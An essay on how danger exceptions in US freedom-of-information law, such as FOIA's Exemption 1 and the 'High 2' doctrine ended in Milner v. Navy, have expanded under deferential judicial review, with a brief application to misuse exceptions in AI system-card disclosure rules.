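# How danger exceptions in transparency laws expand, and the lessons for AI disclosure rules

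## What transparency mandates and danger exceptions are

A person who lives near a naval ammunition depot may want a map of how far the damage from an explosion there would reach, to help decide whether to move away or press the Navy to store its munitions elsewhere. A saboteur may want the same map to pick a target. Both uses figure in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), which began when a resident of Puget Sound, in Washington State, asked the Navy for such maps. The resident had reason to worry. An explosion at another Navy depot, Port Chicago, killed 320 people during the Second World War, according to The Herald's *High court rules against government in open records case*.

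Legislators usually deal with this conflict by writing a transparency mandate and then adding a danger exception. A transparency mandate is a law, rule or public commitment that requires an institution to disclose information. A danger exception is a clause that lets the institution withhold information because disclosing it could help someone cause harm. But the institution normally decides, at least at first, whether the exception applies, and it may have other reasons to keep the information secret.

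Most disclosure laws also contain other exceptions, which are easy to confuse with danger exceptions. A trade-secret exception protects the holder of the information from competitors, and a privacy exception protects the person a record describes. A danger exception protects people who may have no connection with the record from what a reader might do with it. A trade-secret claim can be tested by asking whether the information has commercial value and whether rivals already have it, but testing a danger claim requires predicting who would use the information, for what, and how much harder their task would be without it. Some records, such as the description of a chemical process, could qualify under both exceptions, and the holder can then choose which to cite. A company may well prefer to cite danger if citing trade secrets would make it look self-interested.

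*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines terms for the kinds of danger these exceptions cover. It defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard. The idea of using fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable team can work out the details from the idea alone. Drawing attention to an especially potent possibility among things that are already public creates an attention hazard. The paper also sorts hazards by their effects, distinguishing enemy hazard, where an adversary grows stronger, from intellectual property hazard, where a firm's competitive position weakens. This is roughly the distinction between danger and trade secrets.

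The type of hazard affects how far an exception can stretch. An editor can cut a data hazard out of a document and leave the rest, but an idea is harder to cut because it may run through the whole text. Attention hazard has no obvious limit. An agency could cite it to withhold a summary of published facts, and almost any frank discussion of a weakness would qualify. Bostrom also saw drawbacks to secrecy. An adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable, and policies that restrict information have often served special interests. He also included a "norm hazard", the risk that people wear away fragile habits of truthfulness by allowing themselves convenient exceptions. Bostrom catalogued these hazards without estimating how common or serious they are, so a claim of danger can fit his typology and still be false.

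### How the Freedom of Information Act works

The best-documented transparency mandate in the United States is the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), which opens federal records on request. Congress passed it because the disclosure section of the earlier Administrative Procedure Act had failed. That section had vague exceptions, and agencies used one of them, for "any matter relating solely to the internal management of an agency", to withhold masses of documents. In *Milner*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier conclusion that the section had become more "a withholding statute than a disclosure statute".

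FOIA requires an agency that receives a reasonable description of a record to make it promptly available to "any person", unless an exemption applies. Apart from barring intelligence agencies from giving records to foreign governments, the Act has no procedure for releasing a blast map to someone who lives nearby while refusing it to a saboteur. This pushes agencies to judge each release by the most dangerous reader they can reasonably expect.

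Only some of FOIA's nine exemptions are based on danger. The table shows each exemption's share of all the exemptions that agencies cited in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026).

| Exemption | What it covers | Danger ground? | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified defence and foreign policy secrets | Yes | 0.21% |
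| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | Not since 2011 | 0.11% |
| 3 | Records that another statute protects | Depends on the statute | 7.11% |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | No | 0.68% |
| 5 | Privileged memos within and between agencies | No | 6.03% |
| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files | No (privacy) | 36.02% |
| 7 | Law enforcement records, where release would do one of six listed harms | In part | 49.82% |
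| 8 | Reports on the supervision of banks | No | 0.02% |
| 9 | Geological data about wells | No | 0.01% |

About half of the Exemption 7 citations also concern privacy. Most of the rest fall under Exemption 7(E), which covers investigative techniques and guidelines whose release could help people get round the law, and which makes up 23.45% of all citations. Exemption 7(F), for records that could endanger someone's life or physical safety, accounts for 0.20%. The clauses that most plainly concern violence and national defence therefore make up a very small part of everyday withholding. Their share doesn't measure their importance, since a single classified file may matter more than a thousand names redacted from routine paperwork.

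Suppose the Navy wants to refuse a request for the blast map. It has 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension, and must give the requester its reasons and the names of the officials responsible. It may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Even then, it must redact (remove) the exempt parts and release any harmless material it can reasonably separate from them, a duty known as segregability. Normally it must also mark how much it removed and under which exemption. For the blast map, the Navy might publish the outer edge of the danger zone and delete the position of each magazine.

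The duty has some force in court. In 1993 a federal appeals court reversed a ruling in favour of the Air Force, which had published some staff survey results and withheld others, because the trial judge had not decided whether the Air Force could release part of what it withheld. The Department of Justice reads the case as requiring agencies to show that the material they withhold contains nothing they could release. Of the requests that agencies decided on the exemptions in fiscal 2025, they granted 74.82% in part and 18.9% in full, and refused 6.28% entirely. Partial release is therefore the normal outcome, but it can mean anything from a report with one name removed to a report with only one paragraph left.

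A requester who loses an appeal inside the agency can sue. The judge then reviews the decision de novo, meaning without presuming that the agency was right, and the agency carries the burden of proof. The judge may also read the records in private. This is especially important for danger exceptions because it lets someone outside the agency test the claim of danger without revealing anything to a potential saboteur.

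### Four ways an exception can grow

An exception can expand while its wording stays the same, so it helps to define expansion and specify what would count as evidence of it.

The definition may widen to cover kinds of record that it used to exclude. Amendments, court rulings and agency manuals can show this, but the strongest evidence is a type of record that agencies once released and now withhold. *CIA v. Sims*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1985, concerned whether the CIA could protect the names of researchers in a mind-control programme as "intelligence sources". An appeals court had limited that term to people whose information the agency could not reasonably expect to get without promising confidentiality. The Supreme Court majority extended it to anyone who provides, or is engaged to provide, information that the agency needs for its intelligence work. Justice Thurgood Marshall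 objected that the majority had adopted the agency's own sweeping definition wholesale. The majority replied that Congress had meant the term broadly from the start. Parties to such disputes will often disagree about whether a definition has grown, because they disagree about what it originally covered.

Officials may also use an unchanged clause more often. A useful measure of this is the number of times they cite the exception divided by the number of decisions about comparable records, tracked over several years. Raw counts are misleading because the number of requests changes. Agencies received 713,168 FOIA requests in fiscal 2015 and 1,707,197 in fiscal 2025, so citations of an exemption used in the same share of requests would have more than doubled. The mix of records also changes. The Department of Homeland Security accounted for more than half of the latest year's increase in requests,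 and a department with so much policing and border work will cite the law enforcement exemptions more often than an agency that makes grants.

A better comparison is between one exemption and all exemptions together. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, told the Supreme Court in *Milner* that reliance on Exemption 2 rose 344% between 1998 and 2006, while reliance on all exemptions rose 83%. A general rise in requests can't explain that difference, but the records may have become more dangerous to release. After the attacks of September 2001, officials had new reasons to worry about maps and building plans. The justices treated the figures as grounds for concern but said they did not doubt that many of the refusals were appropriate. To show abuse, someone would have to read a sample of the withheld records and compare them with the legal standard.

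Secrecy can also last longer than the drafters planned. This can be measured by the gap between the date set for its end and the actual release date, and by the number of extensions. Under the presidential order that governs classified records, the classifying official must set an end date or event. The default is ten years, which the official may extend to 25 for sensitive material. *Exemption 1*, a guide for people who request records from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, notes that an agency can reclassify a record after its date has passed. Secrecy can last a long time without being excessive. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA cites a 1993 ruling that upheld the classification of cryptographic material from 1934, on the ground that an enemy could use it to read other, more sensitive documents in a similar code.

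Finally, the people who check how an exception is used may become less strict. Formally, judges give the agency no special credit, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that in national security cases they often defer to the agency, meaning they accept its judgement because of its expertise or role. A plausible and reasonably specific affidavit is usually enough. A low rate of court defeats for agencies is weak evidence of lax review, because careful agencies would also seldom lose. Better evidence is how often judges inspect the files and what they require from an agency that wants to keep them closed. Weak review also makes the other kinds of growth hard to detect, since nobody outside the agency sees the records that would reveal them.

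### Incentives, and the case for caution

Danger exceptions are usually expected to grow because an official who releases something harmful can lose a career over it, while one who withholds something harmless will probably never hear of it again. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, applied this point to overclassification, which means marking information secret when it does not meet the standard, or marking it too high or for too long. In *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (2023), Goitein told a US Senate committee that officials face harsh penalties for failing to protect sensitive information, and that nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying it wrongly. Herb Lin argued in Lawfare that classifying is free to the person who does it, and people overuse free goods. In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*,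 a former intelligence officer admitted to having disciplined subordinates who mishandled secret documents, even by accident, but never one who overclassified.

Officials can withhold too much without acting in bad faith. Suppose an honest official sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that releasing a map will help an attacker. The right decision for the public depends on how much harm that would do and how valuable the map is to people living nearby. But the official risks disgrace if the map helps an attacker and faces almost no penalty for needless secrecy, so withholding it is safer for the official almost regardless of how much the neighbours would benefit from having it.

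FOIA does allow for disciplining officials who withhold records arbitrarily, but the risk is remote. A requester must first sue. The Special Counsel must look into disciplinary action only if the court orders release, makes the government pay the requester's legal costs and issues a written finding that staff may have withheld the record arbitrarily. The incentive argument therefore seems right that officials will err toward secrecy, but there is no estimate of how far, and much of the testimony behind it comes from critics of secrecy.

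Defenders of secrecy can accept the asymmetry and argue that it is justified, because an agency can release a withheld record next year but cannot take back a published one. They add that outsiders are badly placed to judge the risk. The majority in *Sims* reasoned that a foreign intelligence service can piece a secret together from details that look trivial. It gave the example of a CIA subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal, which might lose its value as a source if the CIA revealed the subscription. In an actual case involving combined details, a court upheld the secrecy of readiness ratings for the Army's major combat units. Each rating was unclassified by itself, but together they would have shown the strength of the whole force. Judges also do not see "the whole picture", in the *Sims* majority's phrase, and an adversary can learn something even from an explanation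 of why a record must stay secret. In *Krikorian v. Department of State* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated an earlier statement that judges lack the expertise to second-guess agencies in the typical national security case.

This is a serious argument, and for some records it should prevail. But withholding a record can also cause irreversible harm, as it would for a family that never learned it lived inside the blast zone. The reasoning about trivial details also has no built-in limit, because almost any fact might be the missing piece of something. An official can easily know more than a judge about the danger and still have worse incentives in weighing it, so it matters a great deal whether anyone else can review the record.

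Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models as the relevant law defines them, now face the same choice. They publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Full results from a test of a model's weapons knowledge would let outsiders check the company's safety claims, but they might also show a malicious user what to ask for. A misuse exception is a danger exception in an AI disclosure rule, covering details that could help people misuse a model. Legislators have begun to write these exceptions, as California's did in SB 53. A federal agency that cuts a paragraph from a record must normally mark the cut and may have to defend it before a judge, but a company that leaves one out of a voluntary system card has no such duty, and its readers may never learn that anything was left out.

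## Classified records in court under the Freedom of Information Act

Exemption 1 is the clearest danger exception in FOIA, and Congress rewrote it so that judges would check how agencies use it. It protects defence and foreign policy secrets, but only if officials classified them properly under an executive order, so the president sets the standard. Under the current order, which dates from 2009, an official with classifying authority must fit the information into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources and methods. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that could reasonably follow from disclosure. A court only has to decide whether the official followed those rules, though for FOIA's first eight years judges doubted that they could.

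### From a conclusive stamp to de novo review

Few requesters sued over classified records at first, and those who did got little help from the courts. One historian sued for an Army file on Operation Keelhaul, the forced return of displaced Soviet citizens. According to *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020), a study of how courts handle Exemption 1, the trial court would have overturned the classification only if it was "clearly arbitrary and unsupportable". A federal appeals court agreed in 1970.

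In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), members of Congress sought a report on nuclear weapons testing in Alaska. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government only had to swear that officials had classified the report under an executive order, and that judges could not read the report to check. The justices reasoned that Congress had chosen to accept the executive's decisions about what to classify when it tied the exemption to an executive order. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the ruling made records automatically exempt if they had been classified under proper procedures. On that reasoning, no court could have ordered the release of a newspaper article that an authorised official had stamped "Secret".

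Congress reversed the ruling a year later, while the Watergate scandal was still fresh. The first version of the bill would have let judges decide only whether a classification had a "reasonable basis". Senators struck out that phrase, so Exemption 1 would get the same de novo review as every other exemption. President Gerald Ford vetoed the bill as an unconstitutional intrusion on executive authority and offered to accept a reasonable-basis test instead. Congress ignored the offer and overrode the veto (Schulhofer, *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*). Judges could now inspect classified files in private, and an agency had to show that a record met the criteria for secrecy in the executive order on classification, as well as its procedures. A Senate committee urged judges to look beyond the classification stamp to "the inherent justification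 for the use of such a stamp".

The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills wrote that it expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit about the details of a record's classified status, because the defence and foreign policy departments had "unique insights" into the possible harm. Courts have quoted that sentence ever since. Some commentators think the committee was trying to placate Ford. The committee also wrote that the government still bore the burden of proof and that private inspection would often be "necessary and appropriate". Judges could therefore cite the committee to support either deferring to the agency or inspecting the records themselves.

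### How judges used the power

At first, many judges privately inspected the classified records in dispute. In 1981 a California court reviewed 340 classified documents. But over the following decade, courts settled on a test that made inspection unnecessary in most cases. The government wins without inspection if its affidavit is reasonably specific and shows that the record logically falls within the exemption, and if there is no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. A requester who has never seen the record can seldom supply contrary evidence. By 1999 one federal appeals court called private inspection "the exception, not the rule".

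The one substitute requesters get for seeing the records is an index of each withheld document and the exemption claimed for it, which courts have made agencies produce since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). In *Deferring to Secrecy*, Kwoka (2013) argued that this and other procedures peculiar to FOIA cases ended up favouring the government. Agencies fill many indexes with stock phrases, the parties argue about whether the index is detailed enough, and judges cite its existence as a reason to refuse the fact-finding that other plaintiffs get.

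*CIA v. Sims* (1985) also encouraged courts to defer to the executive, although it was decided under Exemption 3 rather than Exemption 1. Exemption 3 applied because a separate statute required the head of the CIA to protect intelligence sources and methods. The justices broadened the meaning of "intelligence sources" and called the agency's judgements about national security "worthy of great deference". Lower courts then showed similar deference in Exemption 1 cases. Schulhofer concludes that most courts now apply, in effect, the reasonable-basis test that Ford sought and Congress rejected in 1974.

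A lawsuit over records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 illustrates what this test can miss. The Washington Post requested the records from the Department of Defense in 1981 and sued when the department withheld many of them. Because the case involved 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages, the court took the rare step of appointing a special master, an outside expert who reads evidence on a judge's behalf. Seven years into the lawsuit, the special master read a sample and questioned several of the refusals. The department looked again and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. The department's affidavits and index had not revealed what that document was.

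FOIA still gives requesters more than they would get in most other national security cases. Under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a senior official can certify that evidence is too sensitive to disclose, and a judge may then have to dismiss the whole lawsuit. A FOIA judge can instead order an agency to release some paragraphs of a document and let it withhold others. FOIA lawsuits also make agencies review old classifications, and many end in settlements that release part of a file. Litigation over the abuse of prisoners in American detention centres overseas led to the release of more than 100,000 pages of classified material.

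### The mosaic theory and the Glomar response

Two doctrines expanded Exemption 1 further. Under the mosaic theory, which the *Sims* majority also relied on, an agency may withhold harmless details that an adversary could piece together. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the plaintiffs asked how much the CIA had paid in legal fees. The D.C. Circuit saw no apparent way the sums alone could endanger anyone, but it upheld the secrecy because a figure "could well prove useful for identifying a covert transaction". For example, a foreign intelligence service that already suspected a lawyer of working for the CIA might match the fee to a company the lawyer had set up the same month.

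The theory has some basis, since intelligence analysts do work this way, but a judge has almost no means of finding a mosaic claim false. In 2005 a court accepted one for the CIA's total budget for 1947. A year earlier a federal appeals court had let the CIA withhold everything it had gathered from public sources, reasoning that the agency's own reviewers might release an item without noticing a clue that a foreign service would catch. Schulhofer objects that this reasoning protects the public from dangers that even the experts cannot see, and leaves the judge with nothing to review. Some judges have rejected mosaic arguments, including one in California in 2005. A judge could also ask an agency to explain in private which other pieces an adversary would need and how likely the adversary is to have them.

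A Glomar response neither confirms nor denies that the requested records exist. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a salvage ship that the CIA financed to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A reporter asked for records connected with the ship, and the CIA refused to say whether it had any. Newspapers had already described the ship's role at length, but according to Perlin, the court still accepted that the existence of the records was a classified fact.

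There are good reasons to allow Glomar responses. Suppose someone asks the CIA for its files on a list of foreign officials, one of whom is an informant. If the CIA replies "no records" for nine names and "exempt" for the tenth, it has identified the informant. It can protect that person only by giving the same answer for every name. But a Glomar response removes most of FOIA's safeguards. The agency does not provide an index or separate out harmless passages, and the judge has no documents to inspect.

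In a 2005 case about the treatment of detainees, the judge was concerned that the CIA was using a Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist, less to protect intelligence work than "to conceal possible violations of law". The judge still upheld the response, finding "small scope for judicial evaluation in this area", but rejected another Glomar response in the same ruling.

### What the studies measured

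Drawing on two earlier studies, Kwoka pointed out that FOIA requesters lose in court more often than people who challenge other government decisions, even though Congress gave requesters de novo review, the standard least favourable to agencies. Paul Verkuil expected courts to uphold 40% to 50% of decisions under de novo review, but found that they upheld 90% of FOIA refusals. David Zaring found that courts uphold agency decisions in general 60% to 70% of the time, whatever the official standard. Verkuil's figure was still 89% after he removed the Exemption 1 cases, so fear of releasing a military secret can't explain much of the gap.

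Exemption 1 is harder still to defeat. *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion* (Mart and Ginsburg, 2014) studied rulings on it by the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Requesters won at least partly in six of 163 trial court decisions (3.7%) between 1974 and 2012. Of the factors measured, the characteristics of the parties best predicted disclosure. Politics did not seem to matter in most courts, but D.C. Circuit panels with a majority of Republican appointees had never ordered disclosure.

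A win rate can't show whether judges examined the government's reasons, so Perlin read the reasons. The study covers decisions between the executive order of December 2009 and early 2019. Perlin used all the relevant cases that a legal database turned up outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample of those within it. This produced 106 entries, and a case about several sets of records could supply more than one. Perlin scored the government's affidavits and indexes in each entry from 0 to 3 before looking at the outcome. An affidavit that merely asserted that a record "contained intelligence sources and methods" scored low. A high score required a concrete harm and an account of how disclosure would cause it. Ten Yale students scored a random set of the affidavits, and their average for each one matched Perlin's score.

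| Score for the government's submission | Entries | Government upheld | Undecided or sent back | Government lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69.2%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

Courts upheld the government 76.2% of the time even when its submission was clearly inadequate. Perlin then tested whether the score predicted the outcome, first alone and then controlling for the classification level, private inspection, secret affidavits and the party of the presidents who appointed the judges. Neither the score nor any of the controls had a statistically significant effect. Perlin concluded that most courts rubber-stamp the government's claims.

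The numbers are too small to fully support that conclusion. The 21 inadequate submissions come from only 15 lawsuits, and even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 92%. The government did somewhat better with good submissions than with bad ones. A study would need nearly 300 entries in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of that size, so this one could easily have missed a real effect.

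The scores also have weaknesses. Perlin could not read the secret affidavits the government filed in some cases and, out of fairness, gave those submissions the highest score. They make up 28 of the 41 entries in the top group, so the top score often reflects the benefit of the doubt. Two of the 16 wins on inadequate submissions come from a "stipulation and order of dismissal", which normally records an agreement between the parties, not a judge's ruling on the evidence. The more reliable finding is that judges repeatedly accepted statements that explained almost nothing, when they could have asked for more.

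### A small exemption with a weak check

Exemption 1 fell from about 1% of all exemption citations in fiscal 2011 (4,333 of 424,309) to 0.21% in fiscal 2025. Part of the decline may reflect the surge in requests to the Department of Homeland Security. The figures also leave out some secrecy of the same kind, because intelligence agencies often cite Exemption 3 alongside Exemption 1. Still, the figures do not support the idea that officials now answer ordinary requests by claiming a threat to national security.

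The government has gained more freedom to decide for itself when the exemption applies. Congress has not loosened the exemption's wording since 1974, yet an agency can now use it to withhold facts that are harmless in themselves and records whose existence it will not confirm, usually without a judge reading the records. Precedent makes this worse. In 2017 a court in New York approved a "brief" CIA affidavit partly because earlier courts had approved similar ones. Nobody has scored affidavits from the 1970s as Perlin scored later ones, so the evidence that standards have declined comes from the tests judges announced rather than from a measured trend.

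The decline has been uneven. Several appeals courts have sent agencies back to write better explanations, and Schulhofer, writing around 2015, thought judges were becoming more assertive. In Perlin's sample, though, the government lost outright in only five of 106 entries. Weak review can also affect requests that never reach a court. Mart and Ginsburg argue that because agencies know judges will defer, they routinely refuse requests they should grant.

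### Could the government simply be right?

Defenders of deference base their argument on the Constitution. In 1988 the Supreme Court wrote that the president's authority to classify information comes mainly from the Constitution and would exist without any act of Congress, so a judge who overrules a classification is arguably taking over a presidential power. Perlin answers that presidential power is weakest when Congress has legislated against it, as it did in 1974, and that the judge is only checking whether officials followed the president's own order. This seems right for most cases, since a judge who finds a news report in a secret file need not question the order.

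The argument from expertise is stronger. Intelligence officers spend their careers studying how adversaries use information, while a prison official who refuses a FOIA request has no special knowledge of what disclosure does. Judges know this and fear the consequences of a mistake. They may also trust secret material too readily. In the University of Chicago Law School's interview *Tom Ginsburg on "[Dis-]informing the People's Discretion"*, Ginsburg described a "secrecy heuristic", a tendency to believe a document more because it is classified.

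Experts can also be wrong about danger. In *The Procedural Exceptionalism of National Security Secrecy*, Kwoka (2017) recalls the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam that leaked to the press in 1971. Erwin Griswold, the government's lawyer, gave the Supreme Court a sealed list of the eleven items most likely to do serious harm. The government lost, the papers came out, and Griswold later wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from their publication. This is one famous case, and critics of secrecy retell it because its outcome supports their view. Schulhofer adds that disclosures under FOIA have caused no known damage, but concedes that judges have used their powers cautiously. Their record can't show what would happen if they ordered release more often.

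The high win rates may mean that agencies litigate only over records they can defend. Perlin tried to rule this out by estimating how often agencies drop Exemption 1 claims before a case reaches court, and got about 0.2% for the National Security Agency, 0.7% for the CIA and close to zero for the FBI. But these estimates count only refusals that an agency later reversed, not records it released at the start. An agency that chose carefully what to withhold would have few refusals to reverse.

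Requesters' choices about which cases to bring could also raise the government's win rate. One theory of litigation predicts that each side will win about half of the cases that go to judgment, because the parties settle the obvious ones. The prediction holds only if both sides can tell how strong their case is, and a FOIA requester is suing over a document that only the government has read. Many requesters will therefore bring suits that they would lose even before the judge most skeptical of the government's claims.

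Even if agencies choose their secrecy claims well, that does not explain why judges accept empty affidavits. An agency with a good reason for secrecy can normally give it to the judge, in private if necessary. Officials may have had good reasons in all 16 of those entries and not written them down because stock phrases had worked before. Perlin's criticism therefore applies to the process and leaves open whether the records should have been secret.

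Someone has to read withheld records to learn whether they were properly withheld. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Judge Michael Telesca did this in a 2012 case against the FBI and found that the bureau had used Exemption 1 to withhold information that was unclassified or already declassified. But judges tend to inspect files when something already looks wrong, so their findings probably overstate how common errors are. A fairer test would have people with security clearances read a random sample of the records that courts have allowed agencies to withhold, much as the special master did for the hostage rescue files.

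## Milner v. Navy: what happened when an exception was struck down

The Navy had not classified the blast maps of its Puget Sound depot, so it could not withhold them under Exemption 1. It relied instead on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Those words do not mention danger, but federal judges read a danger exception into them in 1981. Agencies relied on that exception until the U.S. Supreme Court ended it in 2011. Because it ended on a known date, researchers can examine what happened next to the records it had covered.

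### How a personnel rule became a danger exception

When Congress passed FOIA, its committees left two incompatible explanations of Exemption 2. The Senate report described it as covering trivial staff matters such as parking and lunch hours, while the House report described it as covering manuals for government investigators. The Supreme Court preferred the Senate's account in *Department of the Air Force v. Rose* (1976), which concerned summaries of disciplinary hearings at the Air Force Academy. It held that Exemption 2 did not cover the summaries, because the public had a real interest in how the academy disciplined future officers. The justices added that this narrow reading might not apply where disclosure could help someone get around an agency's rules, but they left the point undecided because nobody in *Rose* had claimed such a risk.

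Five years later, the D.C. Circuit turned the caveat into a rule in *Crooker v. ATF* (1981), a case about a manual that taught federal agents surveillance techniques. The court reasoned that Congress could not have meant to undermine law enforcement. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, the court let an agency withhold a "predominantly internal" record if its release would significantly risk circumvention of the law. Lawyers called this rule "High 2" and the one for trivial matters "Low 2." Three more federal appeals courts adopted High 2.

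The idea of circumvention suits a surveillance manual, which a smuggler could read to avoid agents, better than it suits other records. Agencies also used High 2 to withhold the nesting sites of endangered birds, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption*. In the Navy's case, a federal appeals court held that the blast maps qualified because they would show attackers the best targets. On that reasoning, High 2 covered almost any internal record that could help someone commit a crime. Glen Milner, the resident who asked for the maps, thought High 2 "was becoming so broad, it would almost be impossible to argue against".

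### The Supreme Court's ruling

Milner, a community activist, filed the request in 2003 and planned to take the findings to local officials. The Navy refused, and two courts agreed with it. On 7 March 2011 the Supreme Court reversed them by eight votes to one.

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion concluded that Low 2 "is all of 2", based on the ordinary meaning of "personnel", which refers to such things as hiring, discipline and pay. A personnel file is a file about employees, and Kagan reasoned that a personnel rule is likewise a rule about employees, not just any rule they have to follow. The Navy's maps and data "concern the physical rules governing explosives, not the workplace rules governing sailors".

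The government first defended High 2 by citing the House report. Kagan replied that judges must follow clear statutory text over "dueling committee reports." The government also pointed to 1986, when Congress amended Exemption 7(E) to protect law enforcement guidelines whose release could help people get around the law. It argued that Congress had thereby endorsed *Crooker*. Kagan answered that the amendment would have achieved nothing if Exemption 2 already protected all such records. She reasoned that by changing only Exemption 7(E), Congress had suggested that it wanted this protection only for law enforcement records.

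As a fallback, the government argued that Exemption 2 covered any internal rule for personnel to follow in doing the government's work. But agencies can act only through their personnel, so this reading would have covered a huge range of documents. It would also have covered records that fall under other exemptions, making the limits Congress had put on those exemptions ineffective.

Kagan acknowledged that the Navy had a strong interest in protecting the maps and that the ruling would upset three decades of practice. Agencies could still classify a record, rely on Exemption 7 or another statute, or ask Congress for a new exemption.

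Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the majority but wrote a concurrence on one of these alternatives, Exemption 7(F), which covers law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or physical safety. He argued that law enforcement includes preventing crime as well as investigating it, so records compiled to keep a weapons depot secure could qualify. This reading could restore much of what High 2 covered, but an agency would have to show a danger to people, which is harder than showing that someone might evade a rule.

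Justice Stephen Breyer, the only dissenter, preferred to "let sleeping legal dogs lie". Courts and agencies had relied on *Crooker* for thirty years, Congress had known about it when amending other parts of FOIA, and he thought it had produced sensible results. He also objected that Congress would now have to pass a law merely to keep things as they were.

Kagan had the better argument about the text, since a blast map is not a personnel rule. Breyer objected because of the consequences, and he was partly right. Congress acted within ten months, but it passed a narrower exception than the one the Court had removed.

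### What became of the maps

The case returned to the trial court, where the Navy argued that Exemption 7(F) covered the maps. Before the court decided, Congress passed the annual defence bill in December 2011. It included a section, now 10 U.S.C. 130e, that lets the Department of Defense withhold "critical infrastructure security information" under Exemption 3.

The new law has limits that High 2 lacked. Only one department can use it, and only for information that would reveal weaknesses in that department's critical infrastructure. A senior official must find in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm, and the department must make each decision available to the public. Under the department's August 2012 guidelines, the office seeking secrecy must explain the harm thoroughly, and the requester may explain the public interest. The department releases both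 statements with the decision.

The first decision came in June 2012, when Michael Rhodes, the department's director of administration and management, found that releasing Milner's maps would probably help an adversary "identify and possibly exploit vulnerabilities" at the depot. Rhodes accepted that people living nearby had a legitimate interest but judged the harm "much more significant". The trial court had already indicated that it would probably uphold secrecy under the new law, and Milner settled that autumn. The Navy agreed to pay more than $75,000 towards the legal costs, and the maps stayed secret.

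But before the settlement, the Navy released about 20 more pages and removed redactions from records it had provided earlier. According to one document, if a ship caught fire, the Navy would try to move it into open water and scuttle it before it exploded. Together with public maps of the depot, this gave Milner a better idea of the danger to the area. Milner's lawyer, David Mann, said they had obtained the information they were ultimately looking for, though not in the form they wanted.

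The Navy could therefore have given the neighbours some of what they needed years earlier by releasing part of the file. The outcome also slightly weakens the case for secrecy, because an attacker can study the same public maps and released pages. But the withheld maps may be more precise, and an attacker might care about precision more than a family deciding whether to move would.

The balancing test is weaker than it first appears because the department that wants secrecy does the weighing, and it may withhold a record even if the two sides are equal. Still, an official must address the public interest and give written reasons that others can dispute. Milner found the statute "a little more liberal" than High 2 and had already received more than expected from another request to the Navy. That was one requester's impression in the statute's first year, when the department had issued only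 one decision.

### Did other agencies switch exemptions?

The new statute did not help agencies outside the Department of Defense. Later in 2011 the Justice Department advised them to consider other exemptions for records they had withheld under High 2. It recommended Exemption 7 in particular and adopted Alito's broad view that law enforcement includes "the prevention of future illegal acts". It also encouraged agencies to release records voluntarily when they foresaw no harm. The Reporters Committee saw no sign that the government had become more willing to release what High 2 used to cover.

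If agencies switched exemptions, their use of other exemptions should have grown as their use of Exemption 2 shrank. The table compares the year of the ruling with the latest year, using the Justice Department's *Summary of Annual FOIA Reports for Fiscal Year 2011* and its figures for 2025.

| Measure | Fiscal 2011 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption 2 (personnel rules), share of citations | 5.8% (24,440) | 0.11% |
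| Exemption 3 (other statutes), share of citations | 8.5% (36,093) | 7.11% |
| Exemption 7(E) (law enforcement techniques), share of citations | 13.3% (56,491) | 23.45% |
| Exemption 7(F) (danger to life or safety), share of citations | 0.7% (2,876) | 0.20% |
| Full releases, as a share of requests reviewed for exemptions | 53.9% | 18.9% |
| Department of Homeland Security's share of requests received | 27% | 60% |

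Agencies have almost stopped citing Exemption 2. They cited it 79,544 times in fiscal 2009, 64,261 times in 2010 and 24,440 times in 2011. The ruling can't explain the whole decline, since more than a quarter of it came before the year of the ruling. Some of the lost citations also didn't involve danger. Under Low 2, courts had let agencies withhold trivia unrelated to employment, such as case file numbers and routing information. *Milner* ended that practice too, and the published totals do not separate these records from those withheld because of danger.

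Exemption 7(E) is the obvious replacement for High 2 because it also depends on whether release could help people get around the law. Its share of citations has risen by about three quarters since 2011. But agencies cited it less often in 2011 than in 2010, and total citations of all exemptions fell by about 24,000. This is only weak evidence against an immediate switch between exemptions, because the ruling came five months into the fiscal year and the Justice Department's advice came later still. Agencies can also cite several exemptions for the same passage, so an agency that had already cited both Exemption 2 and Exemption 7(E) could drop the first without releasing more text or adding a citation.

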